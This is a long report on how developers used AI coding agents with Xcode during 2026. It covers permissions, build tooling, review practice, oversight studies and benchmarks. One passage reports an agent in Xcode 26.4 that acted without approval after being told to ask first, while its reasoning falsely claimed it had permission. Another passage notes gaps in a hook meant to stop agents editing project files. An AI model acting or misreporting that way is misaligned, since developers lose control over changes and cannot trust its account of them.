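In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, the developer drewolbrich describes accidentally denying Claude Agent access to the Desktop on 7 February. After that, the agent could not read Desktop files attached to a message. The permission request had surprised drewolbrich because the ordinary Claude chat in Xcode could read such attachments freely. The two probably differ because Claude Agent is a separate program, and macOS records its permissions separately from Xcode's.

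Reversing the refusal was hard. Claude Agent did not appear in the System Settings list of programs with folder access. Apple's command for resetting permissions, `tccutil`, failed because the agent has no bundle identifier, the name by which macOS recognizes an ordinary app. drewolbrich deleted the agent's records from the macOS privacy database by hand, then restarted the process that manages permissions and restarted Xcode. That worked, but the deletion command removes every decision about the agent, including, in this case, one about the Downloads folder.

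Apple's release notes had mentioned the problem, and drewolbrich had read them but did not make the connection when the question appeared. According to iClarified's (2026) summary of the notes for the second release candidate, refusing access permanently blocks the agent from that folder unless the developer changes the permission in System Settings or moves the project elsewhere. But drewolbrich could not have changed the permission, because System Settings did not list the agent. Apple may have since corrected the list, but the simplest precaution is to keep projects out of those three folders.

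Pasting a file into the assistant did not reliably send its contents to the agent, and iClarified relays advice to put the file in a working directory instead. If a specification never reached the agent, it might carry on without it, and the developer would have to notice this from the transcript.

### Losing sight of the agent in Xcode 26.4

While an agent works, its transcript lists its actions, and a developer who sees a mistake can press Stop. The transcript also shows some of the model's reasoning, labeled "thinking", which can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has changed any code. For example, an agent might write that it will replace a class the developer wanted to keep.

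Xcode 26.4 made the agent's reasoning harder to read. In March, a developer who had been happy with 26.3 tried the release candidate and started the Apple forum thread *Xcode 26.4* to list its faults. The new version put the reasoning in small bubbles, and the developer could not scroll past the first few paragraphs. The developer could open a bubble only after the agent had finished thinking, when it was too late to step in. The developer wrote that it was "impossible to know if the agent is going off the rails", and later added that the reasoning sometimes turned into a nearly endless loop.

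The agent also took longer to start, on the same project and with the same model as before. Sometimes it said it would begin by understanding the current code and then did nothing. A second user had the same problem and had to send another message to get it going again. Because the reasoning is hidden, users can't easily tell whether the agent has stalled or is thinking about a difficult problem.

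Later in the thread, the first developer reported that the agent would act without approval even after a specific instruction to ask first. Its reasoning included a false statement that it had received permission.

This report comes from one user and includes neither the prompts nor the number of times the problem occurred, but it shows the difference between an instruction and a permission. "Ask me before you continue" is an instruction in the conversation, and it can fail if the model loses track of it or misjudges whether the developer has agreed. The permissions lists apply to particular commands and tools, so they would not necessarily stop an agent from starting work early with tools it is already allowed to use.

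Xcode has a firmer control for chat models. Apple's *Writing code with intelligence in Xcode* describes a button that turns off automatic changes, so that the model proposes code for the developer to apply. For agents, the same page recommends plan mode, in which the developer approves a design before the agent changes any code. The complaint also shows why the agent's reasoning is worth reading, since without it the developer would have seen only that the agent had disobeyed, not that it believed it had permission.

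### Lost logins and partial fixes

The developer's first complaint was about Claude Agent's login, which expired two or three times a day, sometimes in the middle of work. Other people described the same fault in a second thread, *Xcode 26.4 rc*. One of them had first seen it in the third beta of 26.4, on two computers. Xcode's settings still showed the account as signed in, so the user had to sign out and log in again from the start. Earlier in that thread, one developer objected that Apple had released 26.4 with a known bug and asked the company to "test better before releasing".

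Apple employees replied in both threads, mostly to ask for more information. The table compares their replies in the first thread with what changed afterward. Its information on the later versions comes from Releasebot's *Xcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Apple's notes.

| Complaint about 26.4 | Apple's reply | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in small bubbles | Apple knew that they would not open until the agent finished, and asked for a feature request | Xcode 27 has a redesigned transcript, but its first beta notes do not mention the bubbles |
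| Lost login | Apple was investigating and asked about a pattern | Anthropic apparently fixed it in a newer version of Claude's program |
| Slow start | Apple asked for a copy of the conversation, sent with the Bug button | The notes for 26.4.1 and 26.6 list no fix |
| Agent stops midway | The reply did not cover it | The notes for 26.4.1 and 26.6 list no fix |
| Agent acts without approval | The user raised it after the reply | Xcode 27 has dedicated controls for approving a plan |

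In the reply about the bubbles, the employee called this "good feedback about how you're using thinking as progress tracking", which suggests that Apple had not expected it. The developer relied on the reasoning text to decide when to interrupt the agent, while Apple seems to have treated it as a detail to open afterward.

Developers did some of the investigation into the lost logins themselves. One found what looked like a fix in Anthropic's list of changes for version 2.1.84 of Claude's program. Xcode had just offered an update from 2.1.59, but only to 2.1.81, which was too old to include that fix. Apple then released Xcode 26.4.1, whose notes list fixes for the Swift compiler and a framework for collecting performance data, but none for agents. One user still had the login problem after updating. Another, who started the thread *Claude Agent reverts to earlier version in Xcode 26.4.1*,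 found that the update made Xcode treat 2.1.59 as the newest version again. That developer complained that every release of Xcode seemed to bring "a new regression or weird surprise" in the coding features.

Codex users also had trouble logging in. In a later reply in the *Xcode 26.4* thread, a developer with a paid Pro account reported that Xcode had signed Codex out and would accept only an API key. The key worked for a day before the developer reached its usage limit. Much later, a post on Apple's forum traced failed logins on an Intel Mac to Xcode having downloaded agent programs built for Apple silicon. The program that should receive the login could not start, and replacing it with the Intel version fixed the problem. This cannot explain the faults in 26.4, because those agents had worked for hours before they lost their logins.

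In May, Xcode 26.5 added two ways to guide an agent, according to 9to5Mac's *Xcode 26.5 adds two features that make agentic coding more useful* (2026). Developers could queue another message while the agent was still responding, and agents could ask clarifying questions. 9to5Mac expected both to keep an agent closer to what the developer had in mind. However, a queued message can't replace the Stop button if the agent reads it only after finishing the mistaken work. According to Releasebot, Apple's notes for the 26.6 release candidate in June include a fix for a bug that made Xcode hang indefinitely when an agent asked the user a question.

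### Reviewing and undoing the changes

When the agent finishes, the developer can open each file it mentions, and Xcode marks the changed lines with colored bars. By August, Apple's documentation also described a separate pane that compares the old and new versions of every changed file. This comparison is more useful than the agent's summary for finding out whether the agent changed something it should have left alone.

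Xcode keeps a history of each conversation. To undo the changes from the latest prompts, the developer moves a slider beside the list of prompts and clicks Restore. This requires a Git repository, which Xcode offers to create if the project has none.

At Apple's June session, a developer complained that Xcode had no button for undoing an agent's changes, and that beginners do not know Git. Apple's August documentation describes an Undo Changes button, so either the company added it later or the developer had overlooked it. According to antongubarenko, in *WWDC26*, the panel suggested asking the agent to undo its work or going back one turn in the history. The panel also strongly recommended Git to solo developers, partly because agents can read a project's history to find out why someone made a change.

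Git is a safer way to undo an agent's changes than asking the agent to reverse them, because the agent would be editing the project again and could miss a line or remove one the developer wrote. Xcode's history was also a risk in February, when Apple warned in its notes for the second release candidate that some of the history's actions might not work as expected, as iClarified reported. The most reliable habit is to commit the project (save its current state in Git) before giving an agent a task, although Git cannot restore a file outside the project that the agent deleted with a terminal command.

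### Haddad's worry and the case for tests

Paul Haddad found it hard to keep reading the comparison closely when checking an agent's work. The agents had impressed him in a test project, as Tsai records on 5 February. Apart from copyright, his main concern was that they made it too easy to trust the code. He would start by reading line by line, but "after a few minutes its hard not to skim".

Attention tends to lapse during any long review, and an agent makes this worse because it writes faster than a person can read and most of what it writes looks fine. After twenty good changes, a reader naturally pays less attention to the next one. Haddad was describing a test project, where a missed bug does little harm, but the same habit could carry over to an app that people pay for.

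Developers can instead judge the code by what it does. Troughton-Smith had stopped reading Codex's code by the end of February, though he nearly always had an original app to compare the result with. Tests can partly substitute for an original app. A member of the Xcode team said in Apple's June session that building a test suite helps with every later prompt. If the agent runs the suite after each change, it can detect when a new feature has broken an old one and fix the problem before the developer looks.

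Tests don't depend on a person staying attentive, which answers Haddad's worry, but they help much less when the agent has misunderstood the request. Suppose a developer asks for a recipe app to adjust its ingredients from four servings to six, and the agent rounds every amount to a whole number. If the agent also writes the test, the test may check for the rounded amounts and pass, even though one and a half teaspoons of salt has become two. Apple's summary of the session calls this the subtlest kind of mistake, in which the agent does not share an assumption that the developer never stated. It advises against assuming that working code is correct.

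A sensible compromise is to read the tests closely and the rest selectively. Tests are often shorter than the code they check and include the expected results, so wrong assumptions are easier to spot there. Code that stores data, handles payments or requires new privileges is still worth reading in full.

A member of Apple's panel makes review easier in another way, by outlining the code before involving the agent. The panelist declares the main types, fills in some of their properties and leaves comments where the rest should go. The reviewer then knows roughly what belongs where, so an extra class or a moved function stands out.

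Another developer at the session was worried about beginners who end up with working code they cannot debug or extend. The panel suggested asking the agent why it did something, or adding a line to AGENTS.md that requires an explanation after every task. This is a good way to learn but a weaker check, because the explanation comes from the same model that wrote the code. It may describe what the code was supposed to do and leave out a mistake.

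### How professionals supervise agents

Researchers have studied how experienced developers deal with these problems, though not in Xcode. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 observations of developers at work with a survey of 99 developers. The participants planned before the agent wrote code and checked everything it produced. They found agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones, and generally enjoyed the work as long as they stayed in control.

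This seems to contradict Haddad, but developers can check code by running the app and its tests as well as by reading it. People also tend to describe their habits favorably in a survey, and may read more carefully when a researcher is watching. The study is from 2025, when agents were much less capable, so developers had more reason to distrust them and less code to read.

A newer study, *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), examined how experienced developers supervise agents during 40-minute sessions on their own tasks. Participants had to have at least three years of professional or comparable research experience and use agents regularly. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers combined their comments with diagrams of each person's workflow. The researchers started from an older theory of how people supervise automated systems. The method is good for finding out what supervision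 involves, but 40 minutes is too short to show whether attention declines over weeks of daily use.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising an agent while configuring it and planning the task, and continue with repeated checks. It describes these habits as improvised and still changing. This matches the reports from Xcode, where developers had to combine permission lists, instruction files, the agent's visible reasoning and Git themselves, and an update could remove one of these.

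## Running agents from outside Xcode, spring and summer 2026

Xcode updates could hide an agent's reasoning or lose its login, but they did not affect agents running in a terminal. Many developers had run their agents there since before Xcode 26.3, and others had moved theirs out of Xcode, as Steve Troughton-Smith did when he switched to the Codex app. Both groups still needed Xcode, but mostly as a set of tools for their agents.

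MinYoung described this way of working in *Feature Request*, a post on Apple's forum. The developer talks to an agent in the terminal, and the agent writes the code and tests and changes the project's settings. MinYoung wanted such agents to have access to Xcode too, so that an agent could find a slow part of an app with Instruments (Apple's program for measuring performance), fix it and measure again. Another developer replied that Apple already let outside agents use Xcode's tools, though apparently not Instruments.

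Agents also lose some features inside Xcode. Claude Agent in Xcode cannot run hooks, which Claude Code supports in the terminal. Devin, a third-party agent that developers can add to Xcode 26.6, loses its slash commands there, and developers cannot switch its model from Xcode's menus, according to its setup page, *Xcode*. OpenAI advises developers to keep building from the command line so that Codex can continue without anyone opening the Xcode app.

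Amplifying's *Swift Coding Agents* found marks left by coding agents on 42.6% of the 395,000 pull requests (proposed changes) to Swift projects on GitHub in its October 2026 window. Claude Code accounted for 79% of the marked pull requests. These figures give only a rough idea of how common agents had become by autumn, because they omit private code, which includes most commercial apps. They also don't separate Claude Code in the terminal from Claude Agent in Xcode, because the two may leave the same mark.

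### One request through mcpbridge

Suppose a developer runs Claude Code in a terminal and wants it to build a recipe app and fix any errors. The developer first opens the Intelligence page of Xcode's settings and turns on "Allow external agents to use Xcode tools". Then the developer registers mcpbridge with Claude Code, which takes one command:

```
claude mcp add --transport stdio xcode -s user -- xcrun mcpbridge
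```

The option `-s user` makes Xcode's tools available in all of the developer's projects. Claude Code now starts mcpbridge with each session and gets the list of tools from it. The agent requests the open windows, finds the tab with the recipe app and asks for a build. The harness sends that request to mcpbridge as a short message:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "BuildProject",
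            "arguments": {"tabIdentifier": "windowtab1"}}}
```

mcpbridge translates the message into XPC, Apple's system for communication between programs on a Mac, and passes it to the running copy of Xcode, as Cursor's *Xcode* explains. When the agent first connects, Xcode displays a dialog and the developer has to approve the connection. Xcode then builds the active scheme, just as it would if the developer had clicked the build button. The errors return through mcpbridge to Claude Code, which adds them to the conversation, and the model can start on the first one.

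mcpbridge cannot build anything itself, so Xcode has to be running. An empty window is not enough, because the agent needs a tab with a project in it. Cursor suggests the arrangement for build servers too, but someone would have to keep the project open there and answer the dialog. Apple began to remove this limit with a preview in Xcode 27 of a server that works without an open project window.

Long builds caused another problem because mcpbridge waits until Xcode has finished. An agent that gives up early may report a failure while the build is still running. Before version 2.1.206, released on 9 July, Claude Code could stop waiting after 60 seconds even if the developer had set a longer limit. A week later, Anthropic changed Claude Code to move any tool call longer than two minutes into the background, so the agent can read other files while it waits. *Building iOS Apps with AI Agents*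 (Crosley, 2026), a continually revised guide, describes both changes in its version of 25 November 2026.

At least one developer found the approval dialog irritating enough to write a tool, xcodecli, in response. In *Reducing the friction of using Xcode’s MCP bridge from external coding agents*, the developer complains that the dialog could come back after every reconnection or change of agent. When a connection failed, it was hard to tell whether the agent's settings, mcpbridge or something else on the Mac was at fault. xcodecli keeps one session alive for longer and has commands for diagnosing and resetting it, but it does not bypass the dialog.

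### mcpbridge, XcodeBuildMCP or a script

XcodeBuildMCP works without Xcode running. It gives the agent 82 tools that call Apple's command-line programs for building apps, controlling the simulator and debugging. By default, a session loads the 20 simulator tools and few others. Sentry bought the project on 10 February 2026, according to API Evangelist's *Sentry acquires XcodeBuildMCP* (2026), and renamed it MobileBuildMCP on 23 September.

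Developers can also put the build commands in a script instead of using an MCP server. The table compares the three approaches for an app in Xcode 26.

| | mcpbridge | XcodeBuildMCP | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xcode open with the project | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Builds and tests | The active scheme | Any scheme, simulator or connected device | Whatever the developer writes into it |
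| Running app | No access | Launches it, taps, types and takes screenshots | Can launch it and save logs, but not tap |
| Debugger | No access | Breakpoints, variables and call stacks | Possible with extra commands |
| Previews and Apple's documentation | Yes | Only by passing the request to mcpbridge | No |
| New files in the project file | Xcode adds them | Only by passing the request to mcpbridge | No |

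According to XcodeBuildMCP's *Xcode IDE MCP Bridge (xcrun mcpbridge)*, the developer has to turn on the connection from XcodeBuildMCP to mcpbridge, and it works only while Xcode is open. Crosley registers both servers separately. He estimates that about 90% of his agents' MCP calls go to XcodeBuildMCP, which he finds faster and more reliable for builds. He keeps Apple's server mainly for looking up documentation and running Swift snippets.

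When Sentry bought XcodeBuildMCP, it said the server could do more than Apple's tools, especially in debugging and operating the simulator. Sentry had an interest in saying so, but the tool lists supported the claim until Xcode 27. In Sentry's example, an agent asked to add a dark mode edits two files, launches the app, opens its settings, flips the new switch and takes a screenshot.

All these tools took up space in the model's context, the text it can consider at once. In Sentry's trials, agents with XcodeBuildMCP used an average of 702,000 tokens per task. Sentry then shortened the tool descriptions, loaded fewer tools at the start and made the server store the project's settings. In 225 further trials, the average fell to 453,000 tokens. The estimated cost of a typical task, without any discount for cached text, fell from $2.30 to $1.27. A short AGENTS.md was still cheaper, at $0.98.

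Since version 2.6.0, released on 1 June, the agent no longer needs a full new description of an unchanged screen when operating an app, and it can send several taps in one call. The project reported that these changes cut time by about 70% and tokens by 68%, but it measured this on a single task in a weather app.

Developers who installed the server under its old name, before September, can still run that package, but it no longer gets updates. The renamed package ignores settings that begin with `XCODEBUILDMCP`, including the one that stops it from sending error reports to Sentry, so developers who had opted out have to opt out again after switching.

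Paul Solt, who has shipped seven apps, uses a script. In Super Easy Apps' *How I Build Apps With Codex (Without Opening Xcode)*, he recommends a Makefile, a text file that gives short names to longer commands. Here is a small one for the imaginary recipe app:

```make
XCODE = xcodebuild -quiet -scheme Recipes -derivedDataPath DerivedData \
        -destination 'platform=iOS Simulator,name=iPhone 17'

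.PHONY: build test clean

build:
	$(XCODE) build

test:
	$(XCODE) test $(if $(ONLY),-only-testing:$(ONLY))

clean:
	rm -rf DerivedData
```

The agent types `make build`, so it cannot get the scheme or the simulator wrong. With `make test ONLY=RecipesTests/ScalingTests`, it runs only the tests for scaling a recipe. The `-quiet` option limits the output to warnings and errors, which should prevent most of the overlong logs seen in Sentry's trials. Solt also likes that he can check the agent's work by typing the same command.

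He does not let his agents use `rm`, the command that deletes files, except through the Makefile. An agent that wants to clear old build products has to use `make clean`, which deletes only one folder. This protects well against a mistyped path but not against an agent that edits the Makefile, so changes to that file deserve a close look.

A Makefile is probably enough for an app whose build rarely changes and whose bugs show up in tests. An agent that has to find out why a button does nothing needs XcodeBuildMCP or another tool that can press the button. mcpbridge is the most useful of the three when the agent writes a lot of new SwiftUI screens or has to add files to an older project.

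### How the project file goes wrong

An older project lists every source file in its project file, and the entries refer to each other. For one file called `Timer.swift`, they look roughly like this, with shortened identifiers:

```
F1 = { isa = PBXFileReference; path = Timer.swift; };
B1 = { isa = PBXBuildFile; fileRef = F1; };
G1 = { isa = PBXGroup; children = ( F1 ); path = Views; };
P1 = { isa = PBXSourcesBuildPhase; files = ( B1 ); };
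```

`F1` records that the file exists. `G1` places it in the Views folder in Xcode's navigator. `B1` marks it to be built, and `P1` lists the files Xcode compiles for the app. Real identifiers have 24 characters, and a large project has thousands of entries.

Without these entries Xcode ignores the file, as the newcomer on Cursor's forum found. If an agent adds `F1` and `G1` but omits the other two, the file appears in the navigator but Xcode doesn't compile it, which is more confusing. If the agent moves the file without updating its path, the build fails because Xcode looks in the wrong place. One missing bracket can stop Xcode from opening the project. Crosley estimates that recovering from that with Git takes 15 to 60 minutes.

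Claude can cause a similar mess without editing the project file directly. It had filled the Mac app of Kingcoherent, a MacRumors forum user, with new files when it should have updated old ones. Kingcoherent was working inside Xcode, where the tools add each new file to the project. If two of those files define the same type, Xcode compiles both and the compiler reports the duplicate. Kingcoherent then tried to repair the project by hand and found build lists that named missing files or files in other folders.

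Other forum users disagreed about the cause. One blamed the AI, and blamed Kingcoherent for letting its output "get all over your project". The same user pointed out that the project file is ordinary text, not "opaque binary" as Kingcoherent had called it. Another recommended using a script to generate the project file from the folders on disk, as their own company does. Kingcoherent admitted being out of practice with Xcode but said that Claude in Cursor worked on the same code without trouble, except that it could not add files to the project.

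Kingcoherent's later posts describe faults that have little to do with the project file. Xcode sometimes showed a change as applied when it had not saved it to disk, and Claude then built its next change on code that wasn't there. After an agent update, a file meant for the folder `docs/specs` was saved in the project's main folder with "docsspecs" at the start of its name. Kingcoherent was approving each change by hand, a feature of Xcode's chat assistant, so some of these faults may come from the assistant rather than Claude Agent.

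The agent also repeatedly failed to read Agents.md. Claude said this was because Xcode didn't load any file automatically. A simpler explanation is that Claude looks for CLAUDE.md, and the project had only Agents.md.

Even so, Kingcoherent had a fairly complex task manager after two evenings, with voice commands, reports and iCloud backup. The estimate for writing it by hand was 8 to 12 full days, partly because Kingcoherent's Swift was rusty. Kingcoherent doubted that someone with less experience could have finished it, because the agent would confidently misdiagnose a fault and make things worse until a person corrected it.

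### Crosley's eight apps

Blake Crosley based his guide to agents on eight of his apps in the App Store, which have 293 Swift files in total. They include a shopping list, a meditation timer, a workout tracker of 14 files and a space shooter with 99 levels. He estimates that agents wrote most of the lines, while he decided what to build and reviewed the result.

He trusts agents with SwiftUI screens, data models, unit tests, repetitive refactoring and build errors. When he changed the shopping list's data model to add quantities and categories, the agent wrote the new model, code to convert users' existing data, and tests for the conversion. These tasks have documented patterns, and a build or test shows whether the agent followed them.

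Crosley thinks agents write good SwiftUI code, but Troughton-Smith and Gui Rambo preferred the agents' UIKit code. This may be partly because Crosley's prompts name an existing file for the agent to imitate, and his instruction files forbid the outdated parts of SwiftUI that models tend to use. He also wrote this version nine months later, about better models.

The meditation timer shows how Crosley divides the work with the agent. The app already ran on the iPhone and Apple Watch, and he wanted an Apple TV version. In about three hours the agent produced 15 new files, including replacements for controls that do not work with a TV remote. Crosley created the new target in Xcode, set up its entitlements, added the files to it and tested the remote by hand. He estimates that the agent did roughly 80% of the work.

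Crosley's worst failure was in an audio visualizer that draws with Metal, Apple's system for programming the graphics chip. He asked the agent for a picture that pulsed with the energy of the sound. The code compiled, but the phone's screen was completely white because one brightness value was 3.5 instead of about 0.3. The agent could not see the screen. After Crosley described the problem, it lowered the value but broke the picture in other ways, and he went back to the old version.

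Agents fail at code signing for a similar reason. They can read the error message, but the cause may be an expired certificate or a setting on Apple's developer website. Crosley does all signing himself in Xcode.

Crosley's firmest rule is that no agent may edit the project file, and he enforces it with a hook that checks the path before Claude Code edits a file. If the path leads into the project file, the hook cancels the edit and returns an instruction to create only Swift files, which Crosley then adds in Xcode. A second check covers terminal commands that name the project file. On newer projects, buildable folders would save him from adding files by hand.

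He acknowledges several gaps in this protection. The hook misses a script that builds the path as it runs. Unless the developer adds another pattern, it also misses `rm -rf Return.xcodeproj`, which deletes the project file but not the source code. The hook doesn't cover Apple's file tools, because their names differ from Claude Code's, and agents inside Xcode don't run it. Developers still need to commit the project to Git before each task.

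He similarly warns that during unattended runs, Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode lets the agent delete and move files in the project folder without asking, although its name suggests that it only allows edits. For stricter runs, he recommends `dontAsk` mode with a list of permitted tools, which refuses everything else. For important changes, he has Claude write the code and Codex review it because the two models tend to miss different mistakes.

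His conclusion that good documentation matters more than a project's size is weaker. He bases it on agents doing better on the timer, which has 63 files and a detailed CLAUDE.md, than on the visualizer, which has 41 files. But the visualizer uses Metal, which he says is hardest for agents, and that could explain the difference by itself.

His account of the agents inside Xcode 26 also conflicts with other reports. He writes that they could not read CLAUDE.md, use additional MCP servers or work beyond the current file. But Fatbobman had added an MCP server to Claude Agent in February and made the agent follow his CLAUDE.md. Codex in Xcode had also alarmed Troughton-Smith by changing every file in a project.

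### Simultaneous builds

An agent that builds and tests its own work can spend ten minutes on one change, so developers start a second agent while they wait. Bartlett (2026), in *Agentic AI Engineering Workflows for iOS in 2026*, calls this very productive but found that it works poorly on iOS when the agents check their work automatically. XcodeBuildMCP allowed only one build at a time, and two simultaneous builds could cause errors in DerivedData, the folder where Xcode stores the output of earlier builds.

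The two builds conflict because both write to the same folder. An agent may also mistake the resulting error for a fault in its own code and start to repair something that works. A developer can avoid this by giving each agent its own copy of the project, for example with Git's worktree feature, and its own build folder. The `-derivedDataPath` option in the Makefile above sets the build folder. Each copy uses disk space and has a slow first build.

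Agents that operate the app also need separate simulators, or one may tap a button while the other is taking a screenshot. Bartlett has his terminal notify him when an agent finishes, so he can go straight to it. He left automatic systems, in which one agent directs the others, to people more interested in them.

### A simulator pane in Claude Code

On 21 July, Anthropic gave Claude Code's Mac app a pane that shows a running iPhone app beside the conversation. Mendes (2026) reports in *Claude Code brings live iOS app testing into its Mac app* that Claude can build and launch the app, look at it, tap through it and change the code until it works. The developer can use the app in the same pane at any time. Anthropic released the pane as a public beta for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, and it requires Xcode with the iOS platform installed.

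XcodeBuildMCP already let agents do most of this, but developers had to install and configure it. The pane also makes supervision easier because the developer can watch the agent test a screen and notice when it tests the wrong thing.

Crosley still reviews every interface change himself, even though his agents can now take screenshots of the running app. He finds that they can confirm that a button exists, a label has the right words and a sequence of screens works, but he does not trust them to judge whether a screen looks right.

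### Benchmarks

Developers mostly report on small apps and tasks they chose themselves. Benchmarks use the same tasks for every agent, but few cover Swift. Tian and colleagues tested 22 combinations of agent and model on 50 features in the Xiaohongshu app, using 449 individual checks. The best combinations completed six features (12%), while the best pass rate on individual checks was 28.1%, so agents often completed only part of a feature.

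Agents did better at managing data than at handling gestures and media, which matches Crosley's experience. Codex with GLM 4.6, an open model from China, also reached the top score of 12%, at $1.30 per task, less than half the cost of Cursor with Claude Opus 4.5.

*MobileDev-Bench* uses 407 reported problems from mobile apps and is not specific to Swift. The models tested solved between 3.23% and 4.23% of the problems when an automated search chose which files they read. They solved 12.7% to 15.5% of the problems that required a change to one file, and none that required changes to six or more. The average repair changed 12.9 files, so these tasks are much harder than most of the requests described in this report.

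Even on Sentry's much smaller tasks, agents ran into at least one tool error in 51% of the trials, but they nearly always recovered.

The Swift scores are for models from late 2025. The closest recent figure is for Android, from Google's benchmark of 11 November 2026 in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*. Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code at its highest effort, solved an average of 40% of 30 tasks. The uncertainty is large with so few tasks, and Google gives a range of 24% to 56%. A full run took 70.7 hours and cost about $1,575, or roughly 2 hours 20 minutes and $52 per task.

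Google also measures how close each attempt came to a complete solution, and the same model scored 80.9% on that measure. A developer who receives such an attempt has most of a feature but still has to find out what is missing.

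## Xcode 26.6 and Xcode 27: how the practice changed from June to December 2026

The agents in Xcode 26.3 could build an app but not launch it, and developers spent the spring working around this and other limitations. Apple fixed many of these problems in the second half of the year. It presented Xcode 27 at WWDC on 8 June, then released a smaller update, Xcode 26.6, on 25 June and the finished Xcode 27 on 14 September (Apple, 2026). The table compares the main complaints with what changed. Most of the details come from Crosley's guide, which quotes Apple's release notes and lists the 54 tools in Xcode 27.2.

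| Earlier complaint | Later change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could not launch the app or use the debugger | Xcode 27 added tools for both | Operating the simulator uses many tokens |
| Agents could build only the active scheme | Xcode 27 lets them switch schemes | The agent has to notice that it should |
| Agents had no tools for project settings | Xcode 27 added tools for targets, build settings and entitlements | No tool for Swift packages |
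| Xcode had only two built-in agents | Xcode 26.6 added Gemini and an open protocol for others | Gemini users were stuck with old models |
| Developers copied skills between folders by hand | Xcode 27 added plug-ins and can export Apple's skills | One export command leaves some skills out |
| Outside agents needed approval again and again | Xcode 27 can remember an approval | The feature is still a preview |
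| Agents could not use Instruments to find slow code | The Xcode 27.3 beta gives them performance recordings as text | Still in beta, though parts are already in 27.2 |

### Gemini and the Agent Client Protocol

Xcode 26.6 added Google's Gemini alongside Claude Agent and Codex, according to *Apple adds Google Gemini coding assistant in Xcode 26.6 update* (Hall, 2026). Xcode 27 beta users had been able to try Gemini since 10 June.

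Xcode 26.6 also supports the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open standard for how code editors and agents communicate. The editor passes the developer's prompt to the agent, then displays its replies, its changes and any requests for permission. MCP, by contrast, connects the agent to its tools. With ACP, the maker of a new agent can offer it in Xcode without waiting for Apple to build it in.

Gemini support mattered more to one developer in Hong Kong than to most, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services there. The developer complained on Apple's forum that several betas of Xcode 27 came with an old version of Google's agent program, which could not call Gemini 3.5 Flash. The developer could use only 3.1 Pro or a preview of 3.1 Flash. Google had meanwhile released 3.6 Flash, which the developer considered better at coding than 3.1 Pro and far cheaper. Claude and Codex users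 had the same problem in February, but they could switch to the other company's agent.

In July, a Claude user on the same forum selected "Default" in Xcode's settings, but an environment variable, `ANTHROPIC_MODEL=best`, overrode the choice. Claude ran on Fable, a model that Xcode's menu did not list, and used up the Max 5x plan's five-hour allowance in two minutes. Developers who have set that variable can avoid this by checking it before starting a long task.

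The built-in agents disappeared for at least one developer. *Xcode 26.6 no longer shows the built-in Agents* describes settings that offered only the switch for outside agents and a button for adding one. Xcode 26.5 still showed Claude Agent and Codex on the same Mac.

### Apple's example: a workout app

Apple's WWDC session *Xcode, agents, and you* (2026) shows how Apple intends developers to work with agents in Xcode 27. In it, Maxwell and Devin of the Xcode Intelligence team add a statistics page to an app that records their workouts. Because Apple is presenting its own product, on an app and a task it chose, the session is more useful as an explanation of the method than as evidence that the method works.

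Maxwell starts by exploring the app. He asks the agent to explain its data models and screens, then to save the answer as two documents in the project. In his next conversation, the agent reads those documents first so that it doesn't have to search all the code again. He then asks it about tables in SwiftUI and about SwiftData, Apple's framework for storing data, because he is not completely familiar with either.

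Maxwell then uses a slash command to turn on plan mode, in which the agent can read the project but does not change the code. According to Apple's documentation, the command is `/plan`, and Xcode also enters plan mode by itself when a prompt asks for a plan. Maxwell asks for a new tab, describes how it should look on different devices and requests a preview. While the agent is working, he queues another message asking which statistics would be useful. The agent suggests several, and he chooses an overall summary and a breakdown by exercise.

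The finished plan is a Markdown document that Maxwell can edit. The agent starts writing code only after he approves it. The first build fails, so the agent reads the errors, corrects the code and builds again. It also updates the two documents and renders a preview for the iPhone. Maxwell looks at the iPad version in the simulator himself, then asks for unit tests. The agent writes twelve, and all pass.

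Devin takes over to refine the design. He has the agent preview several kinds of chart with invented data, picks one, and draws what he wants on an iPad. The agent turns the sketch into a line chart. Finally, he uses inline annotations, which are requests attached to a particular line of code, to ask for a fade-in animation and a different line color. Annotations are a sensible way to limit an agent that tends to change too much, since each one marks where the change belongs.

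Finally, Devin runs two conversations at once. In one, the agent translates the app into Filipino and gives parts of the job to subagents. In the other, it adds VoiceOver labels. Developers can arrange conversations in tabs or side by side, and the sidebar shows which ones need an answer, according to WWDC Notes' *What’s new in Xcode 27* (2026).

Plan mode is the most useful part of the demonstration for developers who had seen Xcode 26.4 start work without approval. They can correct a plan in a sentence instead of correcting the finished code, which can take an hour. In the betas, clicking "Implement the plan?" before the agent had finished writing could start a second, overlapping turn. Apple lists this bug as fixed in the September release.

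But the presenters are too confident about their checks. Maxwell concludes from the twelve tests that the new page is reliable, but the same agent wrote both the page and the tests. Leth, who had Claude write the code for three apps, warns in *Claude Code for iOS development* (2026) that tests written from the code "end up defending its bugs". He takes the expected values from somewhere other than the code, and breaks the code on purpose to see whether a test fails. Devin checks the translation by confirming that the buttons have Filipino labels, but the video doesn't show a Filipino speaker reading them. His test of VoiceOver covers only a few items.

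One developer wrote on Apple's forum that they could not reproduce the first step. They asked the first beta for a walkthrough but did not get the diagrams and clickable links shown in the video, and wondered whether this was because they were using a local model.

### The first beta in use

The most favorable early report is a forum post, *Really happy with Xcode 27 Beta 1 + Claude Agent results*. Its author had Claude Agent review an existing app's SwiftUI code for slow screens and poor style. Several complex screens became visibly faster. The agent also fixed a tinting bug in a Liquid Glass view on the first attempt, which Claude Code had not managed before.

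The developer thought Claude Agent in Xcode was much better at SwiftUI than Claude Code, even when Claude Code had extra SwiftUI skills. The most likely explanation is the guidance that Apple supplies with Xcode, because both agents use Anthropic's models and harness. But the developer did not give both agents the same task from the same starting point, and a second attempt at a hard bug sometimes succeeds only because it starts fresh.

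The same developer complained that the agent used tokens at a "mind boggling speed". The developer said it explained its work at too much length and used the most tokens when allowed to explore the app in the simulator.

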